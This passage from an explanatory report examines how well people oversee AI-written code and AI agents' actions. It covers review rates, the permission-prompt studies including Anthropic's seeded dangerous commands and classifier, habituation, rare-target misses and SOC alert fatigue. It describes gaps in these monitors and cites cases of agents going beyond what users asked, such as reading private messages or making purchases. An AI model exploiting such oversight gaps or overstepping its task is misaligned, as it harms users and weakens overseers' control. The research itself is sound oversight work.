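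Other studies find a smaller gap or none. Agarwal and colleagues found almost no gap by early 2026. They averaged their figures project by project, so a few very busy projects could not dominate the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. It counted a change as reviewed if a person other than the author had submitted a formal review. For changes with no detectable use of AI, the review rate stayed near 80% throughout. For changes with signs of AI use, it was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight.

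The exception in Bodkin and colleagues' data was a group of 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk, with at least 300 merged pull requests in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026. The drop was smaller, to about 40%, when the researchers counted only repositories that stayed active throughout. They classified the accounts by volume alone, regardless of signs of AI use, so this result supports the idea that review declines where the volume is greatest.

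### How much reviewers write

In most of these projects, then, people still review code, but they could be writing less than before. One widely cited result, which Rahman and colleagues also cite, seems to show that AI-written code gets more discussion. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more review rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

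A round in that study is one exchange within a conversation about the code. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, so an increase of 11.8% brings the average to about 1.97, or about one extra exchange in every five conversations. The increase goes along with agents replying to reviewers. When people reviewed AI-written code, two thirds of the conversations continued past the first human comment, with an agent taking part. The average excludes changes approved without comment, so it could rise even if reviewers commented on far fewer changes.

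Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes with signs of AI use, and 46% as many on other changes. As with Cisco's defect density, a lower rate per line doesn't prove that reviewers read less carefully.

The same study found that the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code than in early 2024, or about 2.8 times as much. If reviewers commented at 36% to 46% of the old rate on 2.8 times as much code, they wrote roughly 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments as before. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different sets of changes. Similarly, at the company that doubled its output, the median reviewer's commented reviews stayed at about three a month. In both cases, reviewers seem to have written about as much as before while the amount of code grew.

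These studies compare groups of pull requests, so different reviewers could account for some of the change. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed the same 400 people on GitHub through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience with agents' work, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Easier changes don't seem to explain this, since the median size stayed flat. Approval rates for human-written pull requests in these projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

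The study attributes the pattern to habit under a growing workload. A more favourable explanation is that people learn what an agent does reliably, give it suitable tasks and have less to correct. The study found that the trend followed each reviewer's experience rather than the date. This makes better agents a less likely cause, but it would also be expected if reviewers were learning. To separate learning from habit, researchers would need to know how many of the approved changes contained flaws.

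### Does silent approval mean rubber-stamping?

At the company in He and colleagues' study, about half of all pull requests already received a silent approval before AI wrote most of the code. Reviewers presumably read at least some of those pull requests.

A simple model shows what the figures can and can't reveal. Let k be the share of human reviews in which the reviewer reads the change carefully, and c the chance that a careful reader finds something to comment on. If people who don't read the change don't comment on it either, then

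share of human reviews with a comment = k × c

This share fell from 44% (39 of 89) at the start to 31% (21 of 68) by the end. If c stayed the same, careful reading became about 30% less common among human reviews. If k stayed the same, careful reading was as common as before, but careful readers found something to say less often. The records contain only the product of c and k, so they fit either explanation or a mixture of the two.

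There are good reasons to think c changed. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, which would lower c because a reviewer has no need to repeat a problem that a tool has already pointed out. But pull requests had also become much longer, which should raise c by giving a careful reader more to comment on. If c went up overall, careful reading must have declined by more than 30%.

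The time people spend on reviews doesn't show whether they review less carefully, either. In April 2026 the average active developer at the company submitted 44 pull requests, and people reviewed 68% of all pull requests. If everyone who wrote code had done an equal share of the reviewing, each would have had about 30 to review that month. At half an hour each, this would take 15 hours, or less than four hours a week. The median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on reviews, so reviewers could, on average, have read every change they approved. In practice, a small number of people did a very large number of reviews, and their approvals are the most likely to be rubber stamps.

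Comments don't prove that a reviewer was careful, either. A reviewer can write "lgtm" after a glance, or correct a variable name and miss the access check. In Chromium OS, reviewers were slightly less likely to catch a vulnerability in files with more comments. The substantive share can therefore overstate or understate how carefully people review.

Together, the company records and the survey make it likely that some reviewers are examining changes less carefully than they used to. Comments haven't increased as much as the code has, and a third of the reviewers surveyed say they often review less thoroughly than they want to. The evidence doesn't show how often reviewers rubber-stamp changes. Estimating that would require knowing which approved items were dangerous, as researchers did in an experiment with permission prompts.

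Drawing conclusions about security is even harder, because these studies cover general code review and none of their figures separate changes to logins, permissions or payments from changes to help page wording. The company's reviewers may have skipped the help page and read the payment code as closely as ever, or the payment changes may have been the long ones that nobody had time for. Specialist security reviews may also take place in a meeting or a separate system, where a count of pull request comments would miss them.

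## Why do people approve changes they have not checked?

Anthropic measured careless approval by showing testers one dangerous request among ordinary ones. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can show a permission prompt that asks the user to approve or refuse a command or file change before it happens. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

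Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that checks each action and blocks dangerous ones, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
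| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands that got past the classifier were therefore also harder for people to catch. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone.

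### How far the result reaches

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own projects were at risk, and may have assumed that nothing there could do real damage. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which could have made them more careful than usual.

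The drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who was still answering prompts late in a session. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they could make up a larger share of that group even if nobody's attention declined. In its announcement, the vendor doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. Long sessions may also involve harder tasks or leave people tired.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't behave safely, but points out that the classifier would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. The comparison omits how many harmless commands the human reviewers and the classifier would each have stopped. That number matters because a reviewer who refuses everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless.

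Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a separate test, an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic warned that the classifier does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

A permission prompt also differs from a code review in that it interrupts someone in the middle of a task to get approval for a single step, whereas a reviewer reads a finished change and can take an hour over it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about both. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. The figure for the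 other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully can evidently still approve prompts carelessly, so the 13.6% is a poor estimate of how many flaws code reviewers catch.

Participants in another study did much better with approval prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry approved or refused each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task, and participants blocked 59.6% of these. They had only 18 decisions to make, the prompts described each action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command in a session that could run to more than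 50 prompts. The tasks differ too much to show which of these conditions mattered most, but 13.6% is clearly not a fixed limit on human attention.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In normal use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in its earlier article. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. That makes the approval rate much weaker evidence of careless clicking, because users who read every prompt would approve safe commands too.

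Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A careful user who refuses only that one approves 99.9% of requests. Another user refuses 13.6% of dangerous requests, as the testers did, and approves every safe one. That user's approval rate is 99.99%, which is almost the same, even though they miss most of the dangerous requests. A seeded test can distinguish the two users because whoever planted the dangerous request knows it should be refused. Software teams can run such tests on their own reviewers.

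Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they are willing to say no. But a plan gives them more to disagree with, and they often reject one because they want something else, not because it is dangerous. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% did when it was about to run a risky command. These developers seem to check mainly whether the agent is doing the right job. Similarly, reviewers in the planted-flaw experiments looked for ordinary programming problems unless someone mentioned security.

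Users' settings are better evidence than the 97%, because someone who approves commands in advance can't have examined each one. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any command, or any Python program, which is nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. That can be reasonable if the agent works in an isolated environment where it can't harm anything important, but it can also go wrong. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists automatic approval as a factor in 80 of the 290 reports it analyses.

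### Unable to tell, or too ready to say yes

A reviewer who approves a dangerous change may have been unable to tell it from a safe one, or may have had some suspicion and approved it anyway. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, distinguishes these two cases. It assumes that each change gives the reviewer an impression of danger. The impression is stronger on average for dangerous changes, but some safe changes seem more dangerous than some dangerous ones. The reviewer rejects a change when the impression exceeds a threshold.

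Let H be the share of dangerous items that the reviewer refuses and F the share of safe items that the reviewer refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell dangerous items from safe ones, with 0 meaning not at all. The second, c, is the threshold, and a reviewer with a higher c is more willing to approve.

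An experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, provides both H and F. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an AI agent, of which six were safe and six broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user has told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built the file from raw invoice data. Each group of 20 volunteers saw a different kind of prompt. The last two columns follow from the group totals:

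| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| The exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

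With more information, people became better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones and less inclined to approve requests. The gain between the last two rows could be due to chance. People also took longer to decide, with a median of 33 seconds for the last kind of prompt and 16 for the first.

Some approvals look careless but are uninformed, because the prompt doesn't show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but the script it starts could contain anything, and reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't reveal what. The paper counts uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of its 290 reports.

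The same method shows what is missing from Anthropic's figures. Suppose that testers refused 3% of safe commands early in a session, the rate at which users refuse prompts in normal use. Refusing 17% of dangerous commands then gives a d′ of 0.93. There are at least three ways in which the 17% could drop to 5%:

| What changed during the session | Safe commands refused late in the session | d′ late in the session |
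| --- | --- | --- |
| Testers became readier to approve | 0.5% | 0.93 |
| Testers became worse at telling the commands apart | 3% | 0.24 |
| Some testers stopped reading and approved everything | 0.9% | 0.73 |

Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands at different points in a session, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Even with that figure, it would be hard to tell the explanation in the first row from the one in the last without knowing how long people looked at each prompt.

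### Seeing the same warning again

Habituation is a weakening response to something a person meets repeatedly. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) measured it in a three-week field experiment with 102 students. Every weekday the students installed and ranked three phone apps from an app store the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must always refuse, including permission to delete their photos and to charge purchases to their credit card.

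At the start they refused 87% of the apps that asked for a forbidden permission, and after three weeks they refused 64%. The rate fell even though they saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. The quiz makes ignorance an unlikely explanation. Rarity doesn't explain the decline either, since 37% of the warnings contained a forbidden permission.

The students may instead have learned that nothing bad happened when they gave in. Vance and colleagues considered this "crying wolf" explanation and could test it because about half of the students saw warnings that kept changing in appearance. Ignoring a warning had no bad consequences in either group, but refusals fell only to 76% among students who saw the changing warnings and to 55% among those whose warnings always looked the same. Repetition itself must therefore have contributed, though false alarms may have added to the effect. Students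 were also more likely to refuse a forbidden permission after a day or more without warnings, which fits the idea that habituation partly wears off.

Brain scans suggest that people's response to a repeated warning weakens early. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a person saw a warning (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*). Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues showed 22 people 20 security warnings and 20 ordinary screenshots, six times each (*Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, 2020). Activity in most of the affected areas declined steadily over the six showings, by broadly similar amounts for warnings and ordinary screenshots, while activity rose in areas associated with mind wandering. Participants only had to say whether each image was common or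 uncommon, so these scans can't show whether they would have approved something dangerous.

Pull requests vary more than warnings do, and a reviewer who reads the code will find something new in each one. But the page and the approval button look the same every time. Habituation may therefore have its greatest effect on whether reviewers read the code closely at all. The rising approval rates in *Habituation at the Gate* fit this explanation, but they also fit others.

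### When dangerous items are rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Sawyer and Hancock reported a similar effect for malicious emails in 2018.

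*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that the effect occurs even in trained radiologists and airport security officers. The targets they look for are rarer than those in most experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect as a shift in threshold, which would mean that people who rarely find a target demand stronger evidence before they report one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to lapses of attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

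Earlier attempts to reduce the effect give some support to the threshold explanation. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes to the task that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help them find more rare targets, and neither did having two people search together. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on each answer, increased detection. The bursts also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold would.

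To some extent, a higher threshold is the right response to rarity. Let p be the base rate, the share of items that are dangerous. A reviewer who wants to keep total costs as low as possible should refuse an item when

likelihood ratio > (1 − p) / p × (cost of a wrong refusal / cost of a wrong approval)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the item were dangerous than if it were safe. When half of all items are dangerous and wrongly approving an item is as bad as wrongly refusing one, the reviewer should refuse any item with a ratio above 1, which means any item that looks more like a dangerous one than a safe one. When 1% are dangerous, the ratio must exceed 99, so only very strong evidence justifies a refusal.

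In security, the two mistakes rarely do equal harm. If approving a flaw does 1,000 times as much harm as wrongly holding up a safe change, the threshold on the right-hand side drops from 99 to about 0.1, and the reviewer should act on even a faint suspicion. But reviewers seldom bear the harm in the same proportion as their employer. A reviewer who wrongly refuses a change has to argue with a colleague that same afternoon, whereas the trouble from a missed flaw may come a year later and fall on somebody else. If a missed flaw feels only 10 times as bad to the reviewer as a wrong refusal, the reviewer's threshold is about 10, which is 100 times too high for the employer.

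A reviewer's own experience does little to correct this. If 1% of pull requests contain a serious vulnerability, someone who reviews ten a week will see about five vulnerabilities a year. At the 21% detection rate for the unchecked quantity in the 2021 experiment, this reviewer would catch about one of them and probably never hear about most of the others. Participants in that experiment read a single change, without a long run of harmless ones before it, so they may have done better than reviewers near the end of a busy week. The comparison between code review and finding an object in an image has limits, because working out what code does is a different task and code reviewers find other kinds of problems often enough to stay alert.

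### When a machine has already checked

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement without checking it enough. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on it in 2010, and Hossain and colleagues cite their work to support the claim that people tend to rely too much on summaries they can't verify. In software, the summary may be a green tick next to a pull request. The tick shows that the tests passed, but not whether anyone wrote a test in which one customer requests another's invoice.

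Yan's experiment also tested what happens when software screens requests first. For another 44 participants, an AI model approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the human. Seven of those ten went beyond the task, so refusing was now usually the right answer. Participants still approved 46% of the seven excessive actions, compared with 40% among the people who judged all 18 actions themselves. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the screening clearly did not make people much more suspicious of the remaining requests. The experiment doesn't isolate automation bias, which would require showing people the same request with and without a machine's verdict.

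People may also approve changes they have not checked because they trust the agent. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. This is a correlation between self-reported habits, so it can't show that trust made developers less careful. But it suggests that human checks may be weakest where agents do the most on their own.

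Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review more carefully. Of the developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such knowledge. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, two factors that might lead people both to hear about more problems and to approve more carelessly.

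### Saying yes to a colleague

Unlike someone answering a permission prompt, a code reviewer has a colleague waiting for an answer. Many reviewers in Newman and colleagues' survey felt pressure to work faster. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. How closely people checked an agent's work depended on time pressure, trust, the importance of the task and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues warn that someone who repeatedly approves the same kind of request may be doing so out of fatigue rather than a settled preference.

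Output targets can add to the pressure. The company that doubled its output counted merged pull requests per engineer. Under such a target, an hour of careful review adds nothing to the reviewer's count and delays an addition to a colleague's. A quick approval helps the colleague, who may return the favour. He et al. did not test whether the company's target affected individual reviewers in this way.

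Reviewers may also approve a change because they believe someone else has checked it. A developer may count on a later security assessment, as one participant in the 2022 experiment did, while the security specialist assumes that the first reviewer has dealt with the obvious problems. Each assumption is reasonable on its own, but together they can mean that nobody examines the change for security.

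A second reviewer can make things worse. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 60% of flaws. If two reviewers rely on each other and each catches only 35%, together they catch 1 − 0.65² ≈ 58%, assuming their misses are independent. If they tend to overlook the same flaws, they catch even fewer, yet the pull request shows two approvals instead of one.

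## What is alert fatigue, and what causes it?

An approval records a decision and who made it, but people who stop responding to alerts may leave no such record, so this failure is harder to see. Most research on alert fatigue concerns security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Their alerts are about network traffic, logins and suspicious files, and differ in some ways from warnings about source code.

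*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts the well-known 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. A $1.6 million detection tool flagged the attackers' malware, and Target's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to its SOC in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the alarm. If so, this was alert fatigue, but the record would look the same if a careful analyst had simply misjudged the alarm.

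### How to recognise it

A team has alert fatigue when it leaves alerts uninvestigated, investigates them late, or closes them without examination. This definition is based on behavior because exhausted analysts may still open every alert, and even a well-rested analyst may skip one if the last fifty of its kind were false. *What Is Security Alert Fatigue?*, a page by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, instead defines it as "a state of mental and operational exhaustion". Soliman, Mikkelesen and Seljåsen (2025), in *Security Operations Centers and the Battle between Mindfulness and Mindlessness*, interviewed 12 analysts in five SOCs and found that they alternated between careful and automatic handling to manage their workload, so at least some inattention is a way of coping with the job.

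Burnout is a separate problem and can have causes unrelated to alerts. Alahmadi and colleagues distinguish burnout caused by false positives from burnout caused by management, such as how managers assess performance. Some SOCs judge analysts by how many tickets they close, which gives even analysts who are neither tired nor burnt out a reason to close tickets hastily.

A backlog doesn't prove alert fatigue either. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) uses the term for analysts who are overwhelmed and can investigate only a limited number of alerts. That description also fits an attentive team with too little time. Extra hours would clear that team's backlog, but might not clear the backlog of a team that had stopped trusting its alerts.

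A survey of research by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, defines alert fatigue through three quantities:

| Quantity | How to calculate it |
| --- | --- |
| Uninvestigated rate | Alerts on which analysts made no decision, divided by all alerts |
| False positive rate | Harmless alerts that analysts judged malicious, divided by all harmless alerts |
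| Decline in decision quality | Analysts' accuracy at the start of a shift minus their accuracy later in it |

A team has alert fatigue when at least one of these three quantities exceeds a limit suited to that team. Ndichu and colleagues compare their work with a 2025 survey by Tariq and colleagues, which organises the research by how far software automates analysts' work, assists them or collaborates with them. The survey's categories help a team think about tools, but the three quantities are more useful for deciding whether it has alert fatigue.

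These three measures still miss an analyst who closes every alert as harmless without reading it. If one alert in 10,000 belongs to an attack, the analyst's uninvestigated rate is zero because every alert has a decision, the false positive rate is also zero, and accuracy stays at 99.99% throughout the shift. To notice the problem, the team would have to count separately how many of the real attacks the analyst caught. The three measures also leave out delay, and tracking accuracy over a shift can't detect distrust that built up before the shift began.

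Alerts can be examined too thinly even when the examiner isn't tired. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day scenario, of which 225 were related to an attack. Each of five common approaches missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When the agents' searches for related activity returned nothing, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an empty result shows only that one particular search found nothing. A closed alert may get no further review, so wrongly dismissing one can let an attack continue unnoticed.

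### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In 2000, Axelsson worked out this effect of low base rates for intrusion detection, and Ndichu and colleagues still consider it a main cause of alert fatigue.

Let p be the share of events that are attacks, d the share of attacks that raise an alert, and f the share of harmless events that raise one. Attacks that raise an alert make up p × d of all events, and harmless events that raise one make up (1 − p) × f. Dividing the first by the sum of both gives

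share of alerts that are real = (p × d) / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose one event in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but also flags 1% of harmless events. Among 100,000 events, 100 are attacks, and 99 of those raise an alert. Of the 99,900 harmless events, 999 also raise an alert. The analysts receive 1,098 alerts, of which 99, or about 9%, are real.

A detector that caught every attack would raise this share only to 9.1%. The false-alarm rate matters much more:

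| Share of events that are attacks | False-alarm rate | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

As a rough rule, half of the alerts are real when the false-alarm rate equals the base rate. People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of alerts that are false. A false-alarm rate of 1% means that 1% of harmless events raise an alert, whereas "99% false positives" usually means that 99% of alerts are false. Both descriptions fit the detector in the third row of the table.

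The people who write detection rules have reasons to accept more false alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues note that vendors compete on how many threats their tools detect. Analysts told them that some rules were deliberately loose to cover many variants of the same malware. Suppose a looser rule in the example raises detection from 90% to 99% and the false-alarm rate from 0.5% to 1%. It catches nine more attacks per 100,000 events and adds about 500 false alerts, which may be worthwhile if someone has time to read the extra alerts.

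### When the alert is right but nothing is wrong

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. One respondent estimated that one in 100 investigated alerts was a real threat, while another estimated 50 in 200. The researchers then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, most of them in Britain. The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate for their own SOC, not a measured average. The same analyst added, "but we still have to look at them", so a high share of false positives doesn't prove that analysts have stopped looking at alerts.

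Many of the alerts that analysts call false positives are correct alerts about harmless activity, which Alahmadi and colleagues call benign triggers. For example, a tool might correctly report that a computer runs an outdated version of Java, but the company may already know this and keep the old version because another program needs it. In a false alarm, the reported event did not happen. One analyst described a borderline case in which a retailer sold a product called a "drop table". Each sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, because "drop table" is also a command for deleting part of a database. The SOC couldn't turn the rule off, since a real attack might contain the same words.

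The distinction between false alarms and benign triggers may explain why SOC staff in an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues complained about the volume of alerts but did not regard false positives as a major problem. A better rule can remove a false alarm, but recognising a benign trigger requires knowledge of the organisation. At one SOC, analysts investigated a surge of unusual network traffic and learned that somebody had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another team had to learn that a customer's network was quiet on Fridays because of local working hours. Teams can write exceptions for such cases, but exceptions accumulate and may later hide something dangerous.

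### Three attacks in 14 million alerts

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured what alerts were about instead of asking analysts. It used records of 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has more than 17,000 users and a nine-person SOC.

From December 2020 the SOC received about 25,000 alerts a day. Software handled 45% of them, for example by blocking the sender, and left nearly 13,800. If all nine people had spent eight hours every day on these alerts alone, they would have had about 19 seconds for each one, which is too little time to investigate it properly.

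The researchers sorted the 14.4 million alerts from this later period by cause:

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Even 0.01% is too high an estimate of how often analysts encountered a successful attack. One compromised database server accounted for 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts, and two other attacks accounted for the remaining 13, so there were only three known attacks with matching alerts in 578 days. The failed attempts were real hostile activity, so their alerts were correct by the formula above, but the software had already blocked them and analysts usually had nothing left to do. Analysts can therefore learn to ignore a tool's alerts even when the tool is rarely wrong.

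Most of the benign triggers came from a few sources. Outside security companies set off 2.7 million alerts while working with the SOC on defence tests and yearly compliance audits, and failures in the monitoring tool's own logging produced another 2.6 million. Identifying these sources took a lot of manual work and help from two SOC analysts. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system.

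Alerts led the SOC to seven of the 11 known attacks between 2018 and 2022. Account owners, other parties or other tools found the remaining four, so more attention to these network alerts would not necessarily have caught them. In one of the seven, someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, which raised a single alert on a day with 24,921. The team had written the rule behind that alert after an earlier mining incident, which suggests that analysts can still notice an alert from a specific rule among thousands of others. All three attacks in the later period produced unusual combinations of alerts on the affected machines. This gives some support to ranking machines by their combined alerts, and *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) tests a related approach.

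In the attack on the database server, the attacker broke in at 03:42, the first alert came at 03:44, and an analyst cut the server off at 07:11. The delay of about three and a half hours might reflect inattention, but it might also reflect that fewer people were on duty at night. Yang and colleagues did not record which alerts analysts opened, so their study measures the conditions that can produce alert fatigue more directly than the fatigue itself. Their results also come from a single research centre with an unusually open network.

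### When does it make sense to ignore an alert?

People tend to respond to alerts less often as the alerts prove less reliable, which is called the cry-wolf response. It is different from habituation, which comes from repetition itself, but the two usually occur together in a security operations centre (SOC).

Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they had little respect for alarms that came without a reason, and more respect for alarms from rules they had written for their own network. Such interviews show that analysts trust some alarms more than others, but not how much less they respond when an alarm becomes less reliable.

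Dismissing an alarm quickly can be skilled work. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, showed 12 employees of a SOC real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm was a real problem in 83% of cases, but seldom gave a correct justification. They may have recognised patterns that they found hard to put into words. But without a stated reason, a correct decision is hard to tell from a careless one in the records.

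As with refusing a code change, the right threshold for investigating an alert depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, express it as a probability. An analyst should investigate if the chance that the alert is real is at least

cost of a needless investigation / (cost of a needless investigation + cost of a missed attack)

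In their simulation, a missed attack is 10 times as bad as a needless investigation, which puts the threshold for investigating at 1/11, or 9.1%. The alerts in the first base-rate example are real 9.0% of the time, so ignoring all of them would be barely justified. If a missed attack is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.1% and the analyst should investigate every one of those alerts.

The formula assumes that there is time to investigate everything worth investigating. The invented team of two receives 300 alerts a week and needs 10 minutes for each. Suppose it has 20 hours for them, enough for 120. Suppose also that 100 of the alerts come from rules that are right 9% of the time and 200 from rules that are right 1% of the time, so that 11 are real on average. The choice of alerts then makes a large difference:

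| Which alerts the team opens | Alerts opened | Real alerts found, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random selection | 120 | 4.4 |
| All 100 from the better rules and 20 others | 120 | 9.2 |
| 9% of those from the better rules and 1% of the others | 11 | 0.8 |

The second approach leaves 180 alerts unopened but is a sensible use of the time. The third misses more than 90% of the real alerts, though it may feel reasonable because the team responds to each kind of alert about as often as that kind turns out to be real. We can't distinguish these approaches by their uninvestigated rates unless we also know which alerts the team skipped.

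Ignoring alerts becomes a failure when the reasons for it no longer hold and nobody can tell. Suppose the share of real alerts from the weaker rules rises from 1% to 10%. A team that opens none of these alerts will keep believing they are worthless, while a team that still opens 20 a week has an 88% chance of finding at least one real alert in the first week (1 − 0.9²⁰).

Reviewers also fail when they skip alerts for reasons that have little to do with risk, such as a full queue or a manager who counts closed tickets. Ndichu and colleagues warn that overloaded analysts may suppress whole categories of alerts, skim by severity or rely too heavily on a tool's severity scores. A capable attacker can exploit these habits, for example by keeping to activity that a tool rates as minor.

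### What hospital drug alerts can teach

*Alert fatigue explained*, a page by the security vendor Vectra AI, traces the idea to hospitals, where nurses became less sensitive to monitors that beeped constantly. Medication alerts are a closer parallel to triage. Prescribing software warns a doctor about an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the warning. In many hospitals and clinics, doctors override most of these alerts. But an override can be correct, for example when a patient has taken both drugs safely for years, and the warning is then much like a benign trigger. A high override rate therefore doesn't by itself show that doctors are careless.

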